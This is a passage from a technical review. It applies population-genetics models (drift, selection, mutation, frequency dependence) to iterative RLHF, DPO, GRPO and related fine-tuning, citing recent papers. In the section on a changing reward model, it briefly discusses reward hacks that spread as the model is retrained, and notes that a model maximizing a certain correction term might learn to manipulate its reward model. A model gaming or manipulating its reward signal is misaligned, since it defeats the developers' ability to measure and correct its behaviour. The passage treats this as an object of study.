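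The conclusions about STaR and DPO depend on particular assumptions. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give each correct solution under STaR a fitness proportional to its current probability. If a model instead learned to reproduce the correct samples exactly, two solutions at 60% and 20% would stay at three to one on average, and STaR would be as neutral as they say GRPO is. Their DPO score depends on a solution's probability but not on its probability under the reference model. When rewards are tied, an ideal round of DPO restores the reference model's proportions, so it makes the tied solutions equally likely only if the reference model produces them equally often.

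Their claim about GRPO is also disputed. Lochab and colleagues, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) in *Rate or Fate?*, find that its gradient steps on average favour the more common of two correct answers. If this bias exists, drift first makes one answer slightly more common, and the bias then enlarges the difference. A later section covers this dispute.

### How large is the population in reinforcement learning?

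Each gradient step moves the model only a small part of the way toward the frequencies in the group, which greatly reduces the noise. Diversity therefore lasts longer than it would if the population size were equal to the group size. In that case, with 16 responses per prompt, half of the diversity would be gone after 11 steps.

Rad and colleagues calculate that a group of G responses adds Wright-Fisher noise whose size is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G. They separate this from errors in the rewards, because it would occur even with a perfect checker. If each step moves the probabilities by a fraction η of the distance to the sampled frequencies, the variance of the noise is η² p(1 − p)/G, compared with p(1 − p)/n in the Wright-Fisher model. Training therefore drifts like a population of

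n = G/η².

With 16 responses and η = 0.1, this is 1,600. With η = 0.01, it is 160,000, and drift would need about 110,000 steps on the same prompt to remove half of the diversity. A typical run visits each prompt far fewer times than that. Unless the steps are large, drift alone is too slow to explain a marked loss of diversity on a single prompt, so a systematic bias toward common answers is the more likely cause. Changes that carry over from other prompts could also contribute, but a model of one prompt leaves them out.

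Drift under GRPO also slows as the model improves. If all 16 responses in a group are correct, each reward equals the average and there is no update. Rad and colleagues treat the effect of rewards on the noise as a factor of order one, but this factor falls toward zero once mistakes become rare. Most drift among correct answers should therefore happen while the model still often gets the problem wrong. Drift does not slow in this way under fine-tuning on correct samples, which continues to resample even when every answer is right.

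### A better response that starts out rare

In the running one-in-a-million example with b = 0.1, the best response reaches a probability of one half after about 138 ideal rounds with a moving reference. But with 1,000 samples a round, it has only a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in the first round's sample. If it doesn't appear and the next model copies the sample exactly, its probability drops to zero. A network that smooths might instead keep its probability near one in a million, and it would then appear about once in 1,000 rounds.

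Even then, it usually disappears again. A single copy in 1,000 samples gives the response a probability of 0.1%, and the next sample contains about 1 + s copies on average, where s is its relative fitness advantage. The actual number varies roughly as a Poisson distribution, so there is a 33% chance of no copies at all when s is 0.105, as it is here. Suresh and colleagues use the same Poisson recursion with s = 0. For positive s, the probability π that the copy's descendants survive the early rounds and go on to spread satisfies

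1 − π = exp(−(1 + s) π).

For small s the solution is about 2s, as Haldane found in the 1920s. Here the exact value is 18%. An exact copier would end up with the best response in only about one run in 5,400, whereas under the infinite-sample theory it would do so in every run. A smoothing network would need about 5,400 rounds on average before a copy takes hold. Stronger selection raises a single copy's chance of survival, to 92% at b = 1, but doesn't shorten the wait for a copy to appear.

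Anchoring by linear mixing ensures that the response can always return, but very slowly. At u = 0.05, 50 of the 1,000 examples come from the initial model, so a new copy arrives about once in 20,000 rounds. The anchor also halves the response's advantage, to about 5%, which halves a new copy's chance of survival, to about 9%. The average wait for a copy that survives is therefore more than 200,000 rounds. The previous section's figure of 47% applies only after a copy takes hold, and few training runs would last that long. For the infinite-sample theory to be a good approximation from the start, each round would need tens of millions of samples, so that dozens of copies are present at once.

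Drift also limits how much a tiny difference in reward can matter. In the example with two tied answers at 75% and 25%, an extra 0.001 of reward for the rarer one eventually gives it all the probability in an infinite population. In a finite one, Kimura's formula for the chance of fixation is

(1 − exp(−2nsx)) / (1 − exp(−2ns)),

where x is the answer's current share. With s = 0.001 and x = 25%, the rarer answer wins 27% of the time if n is 100, 46% if n is 1,000, and 99% if n is 10,000. Without the extra reward it would win 25% of the time. Advantages well below 1/n hardly affect the outcome, so small samples make training less sensitive to small errors in the reward, but the winner is then a matter of luck.

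### Why one curve is smooth and the other sharp

The share of diversity that survives drift rises smoothly with the anchor weight u, but under selection the fate of a rare best response changes sharply at the critical weight u_c. Drift has no preferred direction and removes variety at a rate of 1/n, while the anchor restores it at a rate proportional to u, so the balance shifts gradually as u changes. The effect of selection compounds because a rare response multiplies by (1 − u)w in every round. The response eventually becomes common if this factor is 1.01, but stays rare if it is 0.99.

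They also occur at very different anchor weights. Half of the neutral diversity survives when u is 1/(2n), which is 0.0005 for 1,000 examples. The critical weight in the running example is 0.095 and doesn't depend on n. Sampling noise blurs it only within about 1/n on either side, where the response's advantage or disadvantage is too small to outweigh drift.

A developer can choose an anchor weight strong enough to preserve variety among equally good answers but weak enough to let better ones spread only if the initial model gives those good answers reasonably often. When worse answers are also present, they make up most of the anchor's samples, and selection removes them again. Variety among the best answers therefore depends on how many anchor samples contain one of them.

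In the earlier example, two tied answers start at 6% and 2%, all other rewards are lower by 1, b = 1 and u = 0.05. With 1,000 training examples per round, 50 come from the initial model, and about four of those contain one of the two good answers. By the formula for m = 4, the pair keeps about 89% of its initial diversity. It would keep only 44% with 100 examples per round, and 99% with 10,000. If the good answers together started at one in a million, even 10,000 examples per round would include one from the initial model only about once in 2,000 rounds. The first good answer to become common would then usually be the only one present, even though the anchor weight is the same and the initial model could produce many others just as good.

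## What happens when preferences are cyclic or people disagree?

A model without an anchor may never settle if preferences are cyclic. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the model's responses compete with its own latest output, each of the three becomes common in turn and the swings grow. An anchor can stop this, but it also moves the equilibrium toward the initial model. When two groups have different favourites, both favourites can survive without an anchor if each group makes a large enough share of the choices and no compromise response pleases both groups nearly as well.

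### Fitness that depends on what is common

In many fine-tuning recipes, people compare responses that the current model wrote, so a response's chance of winning depends on what else the model tends to write. Geneticists call this *frequency-dependent selection*. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, have three mating strategies. Each beats one of the others and loses to the third, so none stays the most successful for long.

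A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three raters rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a randomly chosen rater makes each comparison, each response beats the next with probability two thirds. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce this, because its rewards put the responses in a single order.

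IPO uses win rates directly, so a response's fitness is exp(b × win rate) and changes whenever its opponents change. DPO fits rewards instead, but when preferences are cyclic, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses people compared. Chen and colleagues find the same kinds of long-run behaviour under both methods.

### Rock-paper-scissors preferences

Each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, where a is 1/6 for the three raters. If the model gives all three responses equally often, each wins half of its comparisons and their frequencies don't change. If A becomes slightly more common, C does better because it beats A. Once C is common, B does better, and then A again.

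Suppose that the initial model gives the three responses equally often, and that a share q of the opponents comes from the current model and the rest from the same even mixture. Under geometric mixing, Chen and colleagues prove that the model keeps oscillating if

(1 − u)² + a² b² q² / 3 > 1.

On the log-probability scale, the anchor shrinks a small departure from the even mixture to 1 − u times its size. Competition adds a push at right angles to the departure and abq/√3 times as large as the departure. By Pythagoras's theorem, the left-hand side is the squared length of the result.

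Without an anchor, the left-hand side exceeds 1 however gentle the updates are. With b = 1 and all opponents drawn from the current model, the three raters' preferences take the model through a full circuit in about 65 rounds, and the swings grow by about 35% per circuit without ever levelling off. The average of the three log-probabilities falls in every round, so the model gets closer to giving a single response, and each favourite lasts longer before the next one replaces it. With finite samples, one of the rare responses would eventually disappear by chance, and the better of the remaining two would then take over.

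The next table gives the smallest anchor weight that makes small swings fade, again for the three raters and q = 1. By the same calculation, small swings fade under linear mixing when (1 − u)² × (1 + a²b²q²/3) < 1.

| Selection strength b | Geometric mixing | Linear mixing | Weight that guarantees convergence under geometric mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
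| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.28 | none |

When b is above about 10.4, geometric mixing cannot stop the swings at any anchor weight. Even at u = 1, where the reference is always the initial model, each round responds so strongly to the previous round's output that it overshoots. Linear mixing can always stop the swings, because a large enough share of the initial model weakens any response enough.

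Gentler updates (smaller b) help damp the swings even if the anchor weight u shrinks in proportion, because the critical weight is roughly a²b²q²/6 when b is small. For example, the swings grow with b = 1 and u = 0.003 but fade with b = 0.5 and u = 0.0015, although both settings have the same equilibrium. Drawing fewer opponents from the current model works the same way as lowering b.

The last column of the table comes from a theorem that covers any preferences and any starting point. If P is the table of win probabilities, Chen and colleagues prove that geometric mixing converges to a single equilibrium whenever

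u > (b q / 2) × ‖P − 1/2‖,

where the double bars stand for the most that multiplying by the table can stretch a list of numbers. At b = 1, this asks for an anchor about 30 times as heavy as the one that is enough near the even mixture. One reason is that the proof adds the effects of the anchor and the competition as if they acted in the same direction. Chen and colleagues describe the stretching factor as a measure of how strongly preferences can cycle, but it is also positive when there are only two responses and no cycle is possible. In that case the difference in win rates is constant, and any positive anchor weight leads to convergence.

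Chen and colleagues' simulations with HelpSteer ratings included 118 preference tables with cycles. The researchers measured how much each response's probability still varied late in the run. The variation stayed near zero when updates were gentle and the anchor was strong, and on average it rose as bq rose or u fell. The tables differed widely, which makes sense because the condition depends on the preferences. With one table, the model kept circling when u was 0.55 and bq was 8. Only 1.6% of tables had cycles, and these arose from the random choice of quality for each comparison, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often real raters' preferences are cyclic.

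A cycle may also go unnoticed at first. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) studies a loop with a fixed reference in which each round's opponents come from the previous round's model. When preferences are nearly transitive, the first round acts like ordinary RLHF, where a response's reward is its average advantage over the initial model's output. The cyclic part of the preferences begins to have an effect in the second round, and later rounds add very little. If the reference moved, that effect would keep building up.

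### How mutation stops the circling

The *replicator-mutator equation* combines selection and mutation in continuous time:

rate of change of p(y) = p(y) × (payoff of y − average payoff) + μ × (c(y) − p(y)),

where μ is the mutation rate and c is the distribution that mutants come from. If b and u are small, a round of linear mixing is approximately a step of length b in this equation, with c = p0 and μ = u/b.

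Without mutation, a rock-paper-scissors population governed by the equation moves around a closed loop. Any positive μ turns the loop into an inward spiral. Training in rounds needs a minimum anchor weight to spiral inward, because each round's update is based on the model at the start of the round, which moves the model slightly outside the loop.

*Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki, 2022) uses mutation to make learning algorithms settle in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Comparing responses is such a game if the payoff is the win probability minus one half. A standard method, follow the regularized leader, chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their total past payoff. This matches ideal rounds with a moving reference, and in rock-paper-scissors the probabilities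 circle without settling. Abe and colleagues add μ(c/p − 1) to each action's payoff, which favors actions that have become rare. They prove that the continuous-time version follows the replicator-mutator equation and approaches a unique equilibrium exponentially fast.

One test used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock's win over scissors counts three times as much as the other wins. The method with mutation settled in this game, where the standard method kept circling. It still came close to settling when players saw only the payoff of the action they had just taken, but a rival method designed to prevent circling did not.

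### What it costs to settle

Mutation moves the equilibrium toward the source of the mutants. In the lopsided game, the *Nash equilibrium*, a mixture that no other mixture beats on average, is to play paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. If mutants come equally from all three actions, solving the equation gives 59% paper at μ = 0.01, 42% at μ = 0.1 and 33% at μ = 1, which is close to random play. Abe and colleagues prove that, once play settles, the two players' possible gains from switching to their best replies add up to at most 2μ. In their simulations, they removed this error by copying the current strategy into c every few thousand rounds.

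Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to language models. Each training stage has two KL penalties, one toward the previous round's model and one toward a stored reference. This is geometric mixing with the stored reference in place of the initial model. Once the model has settled, it becomes the reference for the next stage. Wang and colleagues prove that each stage's equilibrium is closer to the Nash equilibrium than the last, and that the sequence converges to it.

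A moving reference can therefore make the model circle or lead it to the exact equilibrium, depending on whether the model settles before the reference moves. Under rock-paper-scissors preferences, replacing the reference every round multiplies a small departure from equilibrium by √(1 + a²b²q²/3), which is greater than 1. If the model settles first, it ends up competing against its new output instead of its old output, and each stage divides the departure by √(1 + a²b²q²/(3u²)). For the three raters, with b = 1, q = 1 and u = 0.05, each stage cuts the departure by more than half, but the model needs about 100 rounds to settle.

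The practical algorithm of Wang and colleagues departs from this theory. To save memory, it also uses the stored reference as the opponent, so the opponent and the reference change together. Win rates are then constant within a stage, and the model never competes against its new output. Under rock-paper-scissors preferences, every stage would move it further from the equilibrium. Their experiments were too short to show this. They trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, to give safer answers over three rounds of self-play. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred its answers to the starting model's 52% of the time after the first round and 80% after the third. A run with a fixed reference did worse. These results support moving the reference over a few rounds, but safety judgments may not be cyclic.

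Reaching the exact equilibrium also removes the anchor's protection against collapse. If preferences are transitive and one response is best, the Nash equilibrium is to collapse completely and give that response every time.

### Groups with different favourites

People can also disagree without creating a cycle. Falahati and colleagues study retraining in which each choice among a set of candidates follows one of two rewards, r1 for a share g of the choices and r2 for the rest. When the set is large, a response's multiplier is

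g × exp(r1)/Z1 + (1 − g) × exp(r2)/Z2,

where Z1 and Z2 are the averages of exp(r1) and exp(r2) over the model's current output.

Dividing by these averages protects a minority's favourite. When the first group's favourite is rare, little of the output pleases that group, so Z1 is small and the favourite's multiplier is large. Howard Levene described this mechanism in genetics in 1953, using a model in which a population lives in several habitats and each habitat supplies a fixed share of the next generation, however well its occupants do. A type that does well in only one habitat can persist, because it faces little competition there while it is rare. In retraining, the groups of people correspond to the habitats. The earlier model of rater noise lacks this protection, because each candidate's fitness in that model is an average over raters.

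The simplest case has two responses, each the favourite of one group. If each group rates its own favourite higher by Δ, a rare favourite spreads when its group makes more than a share

1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

of the choices. This is 5% for Δ = 3, 27% for Δ = 1 and 47.5% for Δ = 0.1. Sharp differences in taste can therefore preserve a small group's favourite, whereas with mild differences both favourites survive only if the groups have nearly equal influence. The effect of strong selection is the reverse of its effect on cyclic preferences, where it makes the swings harder to stop.

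Falahati and colleagues prove a more general result for sets of near-optimal responses, defined as those within ε of a group's highest reward. The two groups' sets must not overlap, and the initial model must give some probability to each. Let Δ1 be the first group's highest reward minus its reward for the second group's favourites, and define Δ2 in the same way for the second group. Neither set disappears if

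exp(−(Δ1 − 2ε)) < g < 1 − exp(−(Δ2 − 2ε)).

With both gaps equal to 1 and ε close to zero, g must be between 37% and 63%, compared with between 27% and 73% in the exact two-response case. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the set of candidates is very large, and that in every round, all responses outside the two sets have multipliers below 1 by at least some fixed margin.

The last assumption excludes good compromises. If the groups have equal influence and intensely dislike each other's favourites, a third response that each group rates less than 0.69 below its own favourite drives out both favourites. Falahati and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulation with points in a plane. Two clusters survived when the groups' ideal points were far apart, but the model collapsed to a region between the ideal points when the distance fell below about 2.

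Each round also has to mix choices made under both rewards. If each round used only one reward, the log-odds between the two favourites would rise by Δ in some rounds and fall by Δ in others, so the favourite of the reward used in more rounds would eventually dominate.

When the groups' tastes are far enough apart, the first group's favourite gets a share close to g. Falahati and colleagues point out that this share is the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise. When their tastes are closer, the outcome favours the majority. At Δ = 1, a group that makes 40% of the choices gets only 28% of the output. The formula covers only mixtures of the two favourites, so it leaves out any compromise response that both groups might like better.

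In the experiments with CIFAR-10 images, the minority did worse than the theory predicts. When two classes each had half of the influence, the entropy of the class proportions was 1.10. This is higher than the 0.69 of an even split between two classes, so other classes had not yet disappeared. With 40% influence for one class, the entropy was 0.79, and with 30% it was only 0.04, so almost every image belonged to a single class. If the rewards were on the same scale as in the experiment of Ferbach and colleagues, the theory predicts that the minority's class would keep about 30% of the images. The theory leaves out small samples and the network's errors, and either could explain the difference.

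The prediction about distance matched the results better for text. Falahati and colleagues retrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with two target lengths for its output. The further apart the targets were, the more varied its output lengths remained.

### When the reward model changes too

Developers who repeat RLHF often retrain the reward model on the latest model's output. A response's fitness can then change even if nobody's opinion of it does. The equilibrium of geometric mixing, p0 exp(b r/u), applies only if the rewards stop changing.

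The outcome depends on whether a response's advantage shrinks or grows as it becomes more common. Suppose a reward hack's advantage is 1 minus four times its share of the output, because people label more examples of it as it spreads. With moderate b and no anchor, the hack settles at 25%, where its advantage is zero. If instead retraining raises the hack's score as it spreads, so that its advantage is −0.5 plus twice its share, the hack dies out if it starts below 25% and takes over if it starts above. With fixed, unequal rewards and no anchor, the response with the higher reward would win from any starting share.

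Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that standard training can produce the second kind of feedback, which they call *alignment collapse*. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed while the language model improves against it. But each change in the language model's output also changes the data for the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues calculate how the reward model would shift if a given response had slightly more weight in that data, and they add the effect to the response's reward. In a simplified version with squared errors, the added term is

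−(r − U) × G,

where U is the response's true value and G measures how easily training on the response changes its own score. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

The exact term is less reassuring than the simplified one because it gives a bonus to any response whose presence in the data would raise the average score of the model's output, even if the scores become less accurate. A model that maximized this term might therefore learn to manipulate the reward model.

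Gauthier and colleagues first tested the simplified correction on an artificial problem with a known best answer. Standard training approached the answer and then drifted away, while corrected training converged to it. The correction used the true values, which developers would not have in practice.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, for 500 iterations, using another copy of the model in place of human judges. In each iteration, the model wrote eight candidates and learned from the highest-scoring one. On questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the corrected model won 63% of comparisons with standard training, excluding ties. This version used the judge when choosing among candidates, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model's scores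 won 55%, with ties in nearly half of all comparisons. These results show that the correction helped, but they don't show that standard training had collapsed.

In the artificial problem, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and standard training worked much better with a larger one. A flexible reward model can lower a hack's score once people have labelled examples of it, but a small one may not be able to without distorting its other scores. So whether a hack's advantage shrinks or grows as the hack spreads depends on how the reward model learns, which u and b do not describe.

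## Does gradient training follow the selection equation?

Gradient training follows the selection equation only if each round takes enough steps to come close to its ideal solution. A single policy-gradient step changes a response's score in proportion to both its current probability and its reward advantage, so the best response, if rare, can become less likely relative to a good but common one. This mostly affects how long training takes and which of several equally good responses survive. Separately, shared weights can change where training ends up, because an update meant for one response also changes others.

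### What a single step does

Suppose the model has one adjustable score θ for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ). A policy gradient moves every score in the direction that raises average reward fastest. If R is the average reward and h the step size, one step changes a response's score by

h × p(y) × (r(y) − R).

An ideal round changes the score of a response y by b × (r(y) − R), up to a constant that is the same for every response. The only real difference in gradient training is the extra factor p(y), which appears because raising the score of a rare response moves very little probability and so has little effect on average reward.

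The response in the earlier example starts with a probability of one in a million and has a reward 1 higher than all the others. With b = 1, it reaches a probability of one half after about 14 ideal rounds. With policy-gradient steps and h = 1, the value of 1/p falls by about 1 per step, so the response needs roughly a million steps. If it started at one in a billion, it would need a billion steps, compared with 21 ideal rounds.

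The factor p(y) also pushes the probabilities of equally good answers apart. If two answers have the same reward, the difference between their values of 1/exp(θ) stays constant during training. In the earlier example, two correct answers start at 6% and 2%. If the wrong answers are numerous and individually rare, this rule gives the following path.

| Total share of correct answers | Ideal rounds: common and rarer answer | Gradient steps: common and rarer answer |
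|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6% and 2% | 6% and 2% |
| 50% | 37.5% and 12.5% | 48.4% and 1.6% |
| 90% | 67.5% and 22.5% | 89.7% and 0.3% |
| 99% | 74% and 25% | 99% and 0.03% |

Under gradient steps, the rarer answer first rises slightly, to about 2.3%, then loses probability for the rest of training even though it is correct. This explains the disagreement about whether GRPO is neutral between correct answers. Ideal rounds are neutral, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume, but small gradient steps favour the more common answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rescales all of a prompt's updates by the same factor, so it changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow.

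Rad and colleagues prove that the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually dominates the other correct answers. Among wrong answers, the most common ones shrink fastest, so the probabilities of those that remain become more equal. They also find that with a perfect checker, the total probability of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² after t steps. Ideal rounds would cut the odds of a wrong answer by a constant factor each time, which is far faster in the long run.

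With small gradient steps, a much weaker anchor can also keep a rare response from spreading. Under linear mixing with b = 0.1, the one-in-a-million response could spread at any anchor weight u below 0.095. If each round is instead one gradient step with h = 1, the response can spread only when u is below about 4 × h × p0, or four in a million. Above that weight, the anchor dilutes the response faster than the gradient raises it. The response could still remain common if it were already common, so training has two stable outcomes where the selection equation has one.

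### When the KL penalty restores selection

Rad and colleagues compare the two kinds of training as flows. Both use an operation that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and then multiplies each entry by its probability. This operation converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. The policy gradient applies it twice, first to turn rewards into changes in scores and then to turn those into changes in probabilities. A KL-penalized step toward higher reward, with the current model as the reference, applies it once, and for small b this step follows the replicator equation.

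The second flow's label, "GRPO with KL regularization", is easy to misread. The result holds for a step that solves the penalized problem completely. Adding a KL term to the loss and taking one gradient step from the reference makes no difference, because the penalty is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. The penalty affects training only once the model has moved away from the reference, so a developer who reset the reference after every gradient step would be running the plain policy gradient.

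### How the best response can almost disappear

Huang and colleagues show that the factor p(y) can slow training severely. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds, using exact gradients and a separate score for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can cause the slowdown.

The construction has one prompt. The best response has a reward of 1 and starts with probability 1/6, and a runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and starts with probability 1/3. At least 1/ε other responses have a reward of 0 and share the remaining probability equally. As the zero-reward responses lose probability, most of it goes to the runner-up, because the runner-up starts twice as common as the best response and its score rises faster. Average reward climbs throughout, while the best response becomes rarer. Once the runner-up dominates, training stalls because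 little reward remains to be gained and the best response is too rare to produce much of a gradient.

The theorem covers any ε up to 1/64, any step size up to 1/5 and any strength of KL penalty toward the initial model. If training ever gets within ε of the maximum reward and stays there, then at some earlier step the probability of the best response was between

exp(−1/(4√ε)) / 3 and 7 × exp(−1/(4√ε)).

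That is between one in 8,100 and one in 390 at ε = 0.001, and below one in ten billion at ε = 0.0001. The number of steps needed also grows exponentially.

A penalty toward the initial model does not prevent this, even though the initial model gives the best response a sixth of the time. The penalty has to be weak, because a strong one would keep the model from getting within ε of the maximum. Huang and colleagues prove that b must be at least log(4)/(3ε), or about 460 at ε = 0.001, and a penalty that weak pulls the model back noticeably only after the best response has become very rare. The penalty still helps a great deal. At ε = 0.001 and the largest permitted step size, the theorem's lower bound on the number of steps is 680 with a penalty and 4 × 10²⁵ without one.

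The theorem is uninformative at ordinary levels of accuracy. At ε = 0.01, its lower bound on the number of steps is about 1. The stalled model also loses very little reward, because the runner-up's reward is only 3ε below the maximum. Ideal rounds would be slow here as well. At b = 1 and ε = 0.001, it takes about 460 of them to separate the runner-up from the best option.

A second example has a wider gap and is more worrying. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16, the runner-up has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3, and 100 others have a reward of 0. In the first step at h = 1, the runner-up's score rises by 0.157 and the best response's by only 0.042, so the best response's probability falls from 6.25% to 6.16%. An ideal round with b = 1 would have raised it to 11%. Huang and colleagues ran this example with a fixed reference and the strongest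 penalty that still allowed an average reward of just over 0.99. Training took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99. Working through their update shows that the best response's probability falls to roughly one in 3,000 along the way. With no penalty, it would fall to about 2.5 in a billion, and the run would take billions of steps.

With a fixed reference and a positive penalty, the proof shows that training on this example still converges to p0 exp(b r) if the step size is no larger than b. The same reasoning supports the equilibrium of geometric mixing, p0 exp(b r/u), because a round's ideal solution does not depend on how training reaches it. But estimates of how many rounds training needs apply only if each round gets close to that solution.

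### Why resets help, and why the model still collapses

Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at each stage, because the effects of the stages can add up. With a strong penalty, the ideal solution is close to the reference, so the best response cannot become much rarer before the penalty pushes its probability back up.

Huang and colleagues prove that this is enough if each stage is accurate. Let C be the average over prompts of one divided by the initial probability of a best response. If the KL divergence from each stage's result to its ideal solution is at most

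1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

for all T stages, average reward ends within log(2C)/(bT) of the maximum. On most prompts, the best responses also keep at least half of their initial probability in every stage. "Most" here means at least 79% of prompts when T is 100. The tolerance is strict: for T = 100 and C = 16, it is less than two in a hundred million. For a simplified version of PPO, the method from which GRPO descends, they prove that the number of gradient steps grows no faster than about 1/ε³ when a model uses fixed features and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

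In the example with the wider gap, the reference was reset every 100 steps and b was set to 0.78. Average reward reached 0.99 after 2,911 steps, in the 30th stage. The formula for ideal stages, p0 exp(t b r), predicts that this happens at a total selection strength of 23.1, also in the 30th stage, so gradient training followed the selection equation closely. With a reset every 10 steps, training needed only 520 steps, or 52 stages, so each stage made a little over half of its ideal progress. More frequent resets therefore took fewer steps overall, although each stage followed the equation less closely. Resets can't be too frequent, however, because resetting after every step removes the penalty.

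These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a moving reference ends in collapse, the loss of all responses except the reward maximizers. An ideal round never makes the maximizers rarer, because their fitness is at least the average, and resets let their gains accumulate as the other responses are lost. The same process prevents coverage collapse, which is the loss of the maximizers themselves.

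Whether plain gradient steps or accurate stages with resets are more dangerous depends on the reward. If the highest reward goes to a hack that the initial model produces one time in a million, the inefficiency of plain gradient steps is a safeguard, and accurate stages with resets remove it. The safeguard does not work against a hack that the initial model already produces often.

### Methods that stay closer to selection

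The factor p(y) comes from maximizing average reward over the model's own output, and other training losses avoid it. When a model learns to imitate selected responses, each step changes a response's score by h times the difference between its share of the training data and its current probability. If a response makes up 1% of the data and the model gives it one time in a million, raising that to one in a thousand takes about 700 steps at h = 1, compared with about a million for a policy gradient. The earlier results on retraining with selected images or text are therefore more likely to hold than those on reinforcement learning, as long as each round trains for long enough. DPO on a stored set of comparisons has a similar advantage, because the size of its updates depends on how often a response appears in that set.

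Some reinforcement learning methods also fit the selection equation directly. Huang and colleagues analyse the method used to train Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. For each sampled response, it minimizes the squared difference between log(p/ref)/b and the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The current model serves as the reference. A perfect fit would change each log-probability by b times the advantage, but the resulting probabilities would usually not add up to one. The best available fit therefore stays somewhat closer to the reference than an ideal round would. This error shrinks quickly as b gets smaller.

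### When responses share weights

A real network has no separate score for each response. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe the consequences with a simple formula. Let U(y) be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to all of the network's weights. A step on one sampled response z with advantage A changes the log-probability of another response y by approximately

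h × A × U(y)·U(z),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. If this product is positive, rewarding z also makes y more common. If it is negative, y becomes rarer. The dictionary at the start assumed that training on one response leaves the odds among the others alone, and that generally fails.

Huang, Xu and Li measured these products for correct solutions to MATH-500 problems written by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and had another model label the method each solution used. Solutions that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than solutions that used different methods, whose couplings were weak or negative. A method is therefore a better candidate for a biological type than an exact string of text. Coupling between different wordings of one argument matters little if the wordings become more or less common together, but coupling between methods is still important.

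A model that shares weights across prompts can still follow the selection equation. Suppose the model's scores are weighted sums of some features of the prompt and response, and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. An ideal round then adds b times the reward's weights to the model's weights, which produces the required multiplication by exp(b r) on every prompt at once. Huang and colleagues rely on this case for their guarantees.

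The theorem that training ends on the reward maximizers can fail for individual prompts when the shared weights can't express the reward. Suppose two prompts are equally frequent, and a single weight controls how often the model gives long answers to both. A long answer earns 1 more than a short one on the first prompt and 0.5 less on the second. Long answers raise the average reward, so with a moving reference they take over on both prompts, even though they are worse on the second. The genetic analogue is pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits and can spread despite harming one of them. Training still favours high average reward, but only among the combinations of answers that the network can represent.

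### Do shared weights cause accuracy to collapse?

Huang, Xu and Li argue that the loss of solution methods eventually destroys accuracy. In their first theorem, training on one set of prompts moves nearly all the probability onto a single method for a new prompt from the same source. The theorem covers GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO, and assumes that accuracy has not already collapsed. A second theorem gives a minimum number of methods, over all prompts, that a model needs for a given accuracy. If training keeps reducing the number of methods, the number must eventually drop below this minimum, and accuracy falls.

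The first theorem is consistent with the winner-take-all result for gradient steps, but it requires several quantities to differ greatly in size, so it gives no precise time for a particular run. The inference from few methods to wrong answers is weaker, because a model with one reliable method for each problem could answer everything correctly. Accuracy would fall if shared weights spread a method to problems it doesn't suit, as in the example of the long answers, but the theorems do not model that process. Huang, Xu and Li cite earlier work that attributes a loss of reasoning ability to this kind of interference.

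They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent concentration. If the best method's reward exceeds the next best by enough, relative to the strength of the penalty, nearly all the probability goes to the best method. For KL, this follows because the optimal distribution is proportional to p0 exp(b r). The result doesn't apply to two methods with equal rewards.

In their experiments, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and versions of GRPO with a KL or other divergence penalty. To keep the model using several solution methods, they had another model suggest four for each training problem and added a loss term that favoured the methods whose probability had grown least since the start. With this approach, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for the best of the usual recipes. The competition has only 30 problems,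 so the gain is about four problems. Suggesting methods without the balancing term gave no improvement over 43.3%, which supports the idea that keeping methods in balance matters. On MATH-500, the same model improved from 84.3% to 86.8%.

### Many small effects

If shared weights link responses by their features, the genetics of traits such as height may describe fine-tuning better than the genetics of separate alleles. Many genes each add a little to such a trait, and sexual reproduction combines these genes in new ways.

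Suppose a response can have 100 independent features, each of which is initially present half the time and adds 0.1 to the reward when present. The best response has all 100, and its initial probability is below one in 10³⁰. In an ideal round with b = 1, the odds of each feature grow by a factor of exp(0.1), or 1.105. After 46 rounds, each feature is present 99% of the time, and the best response has a probability of about 37%.

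The formula p0 exp(t b r) gives the same answer when it treats every complete response as a separate type, so the infinite-population theory doesn't change. With finite samples, however, a model that could only copy whole responses from a sample of 1,000 would end up with one of those, and the best of them would probably have about 66 of the features. Each feature appears about 500 times in the sample, so a model that learns the features separately can combine them into responses that were never sampled. The earlier estimates of the time until a rare response is first copied are therefore far too high when good responses consist of common parts.

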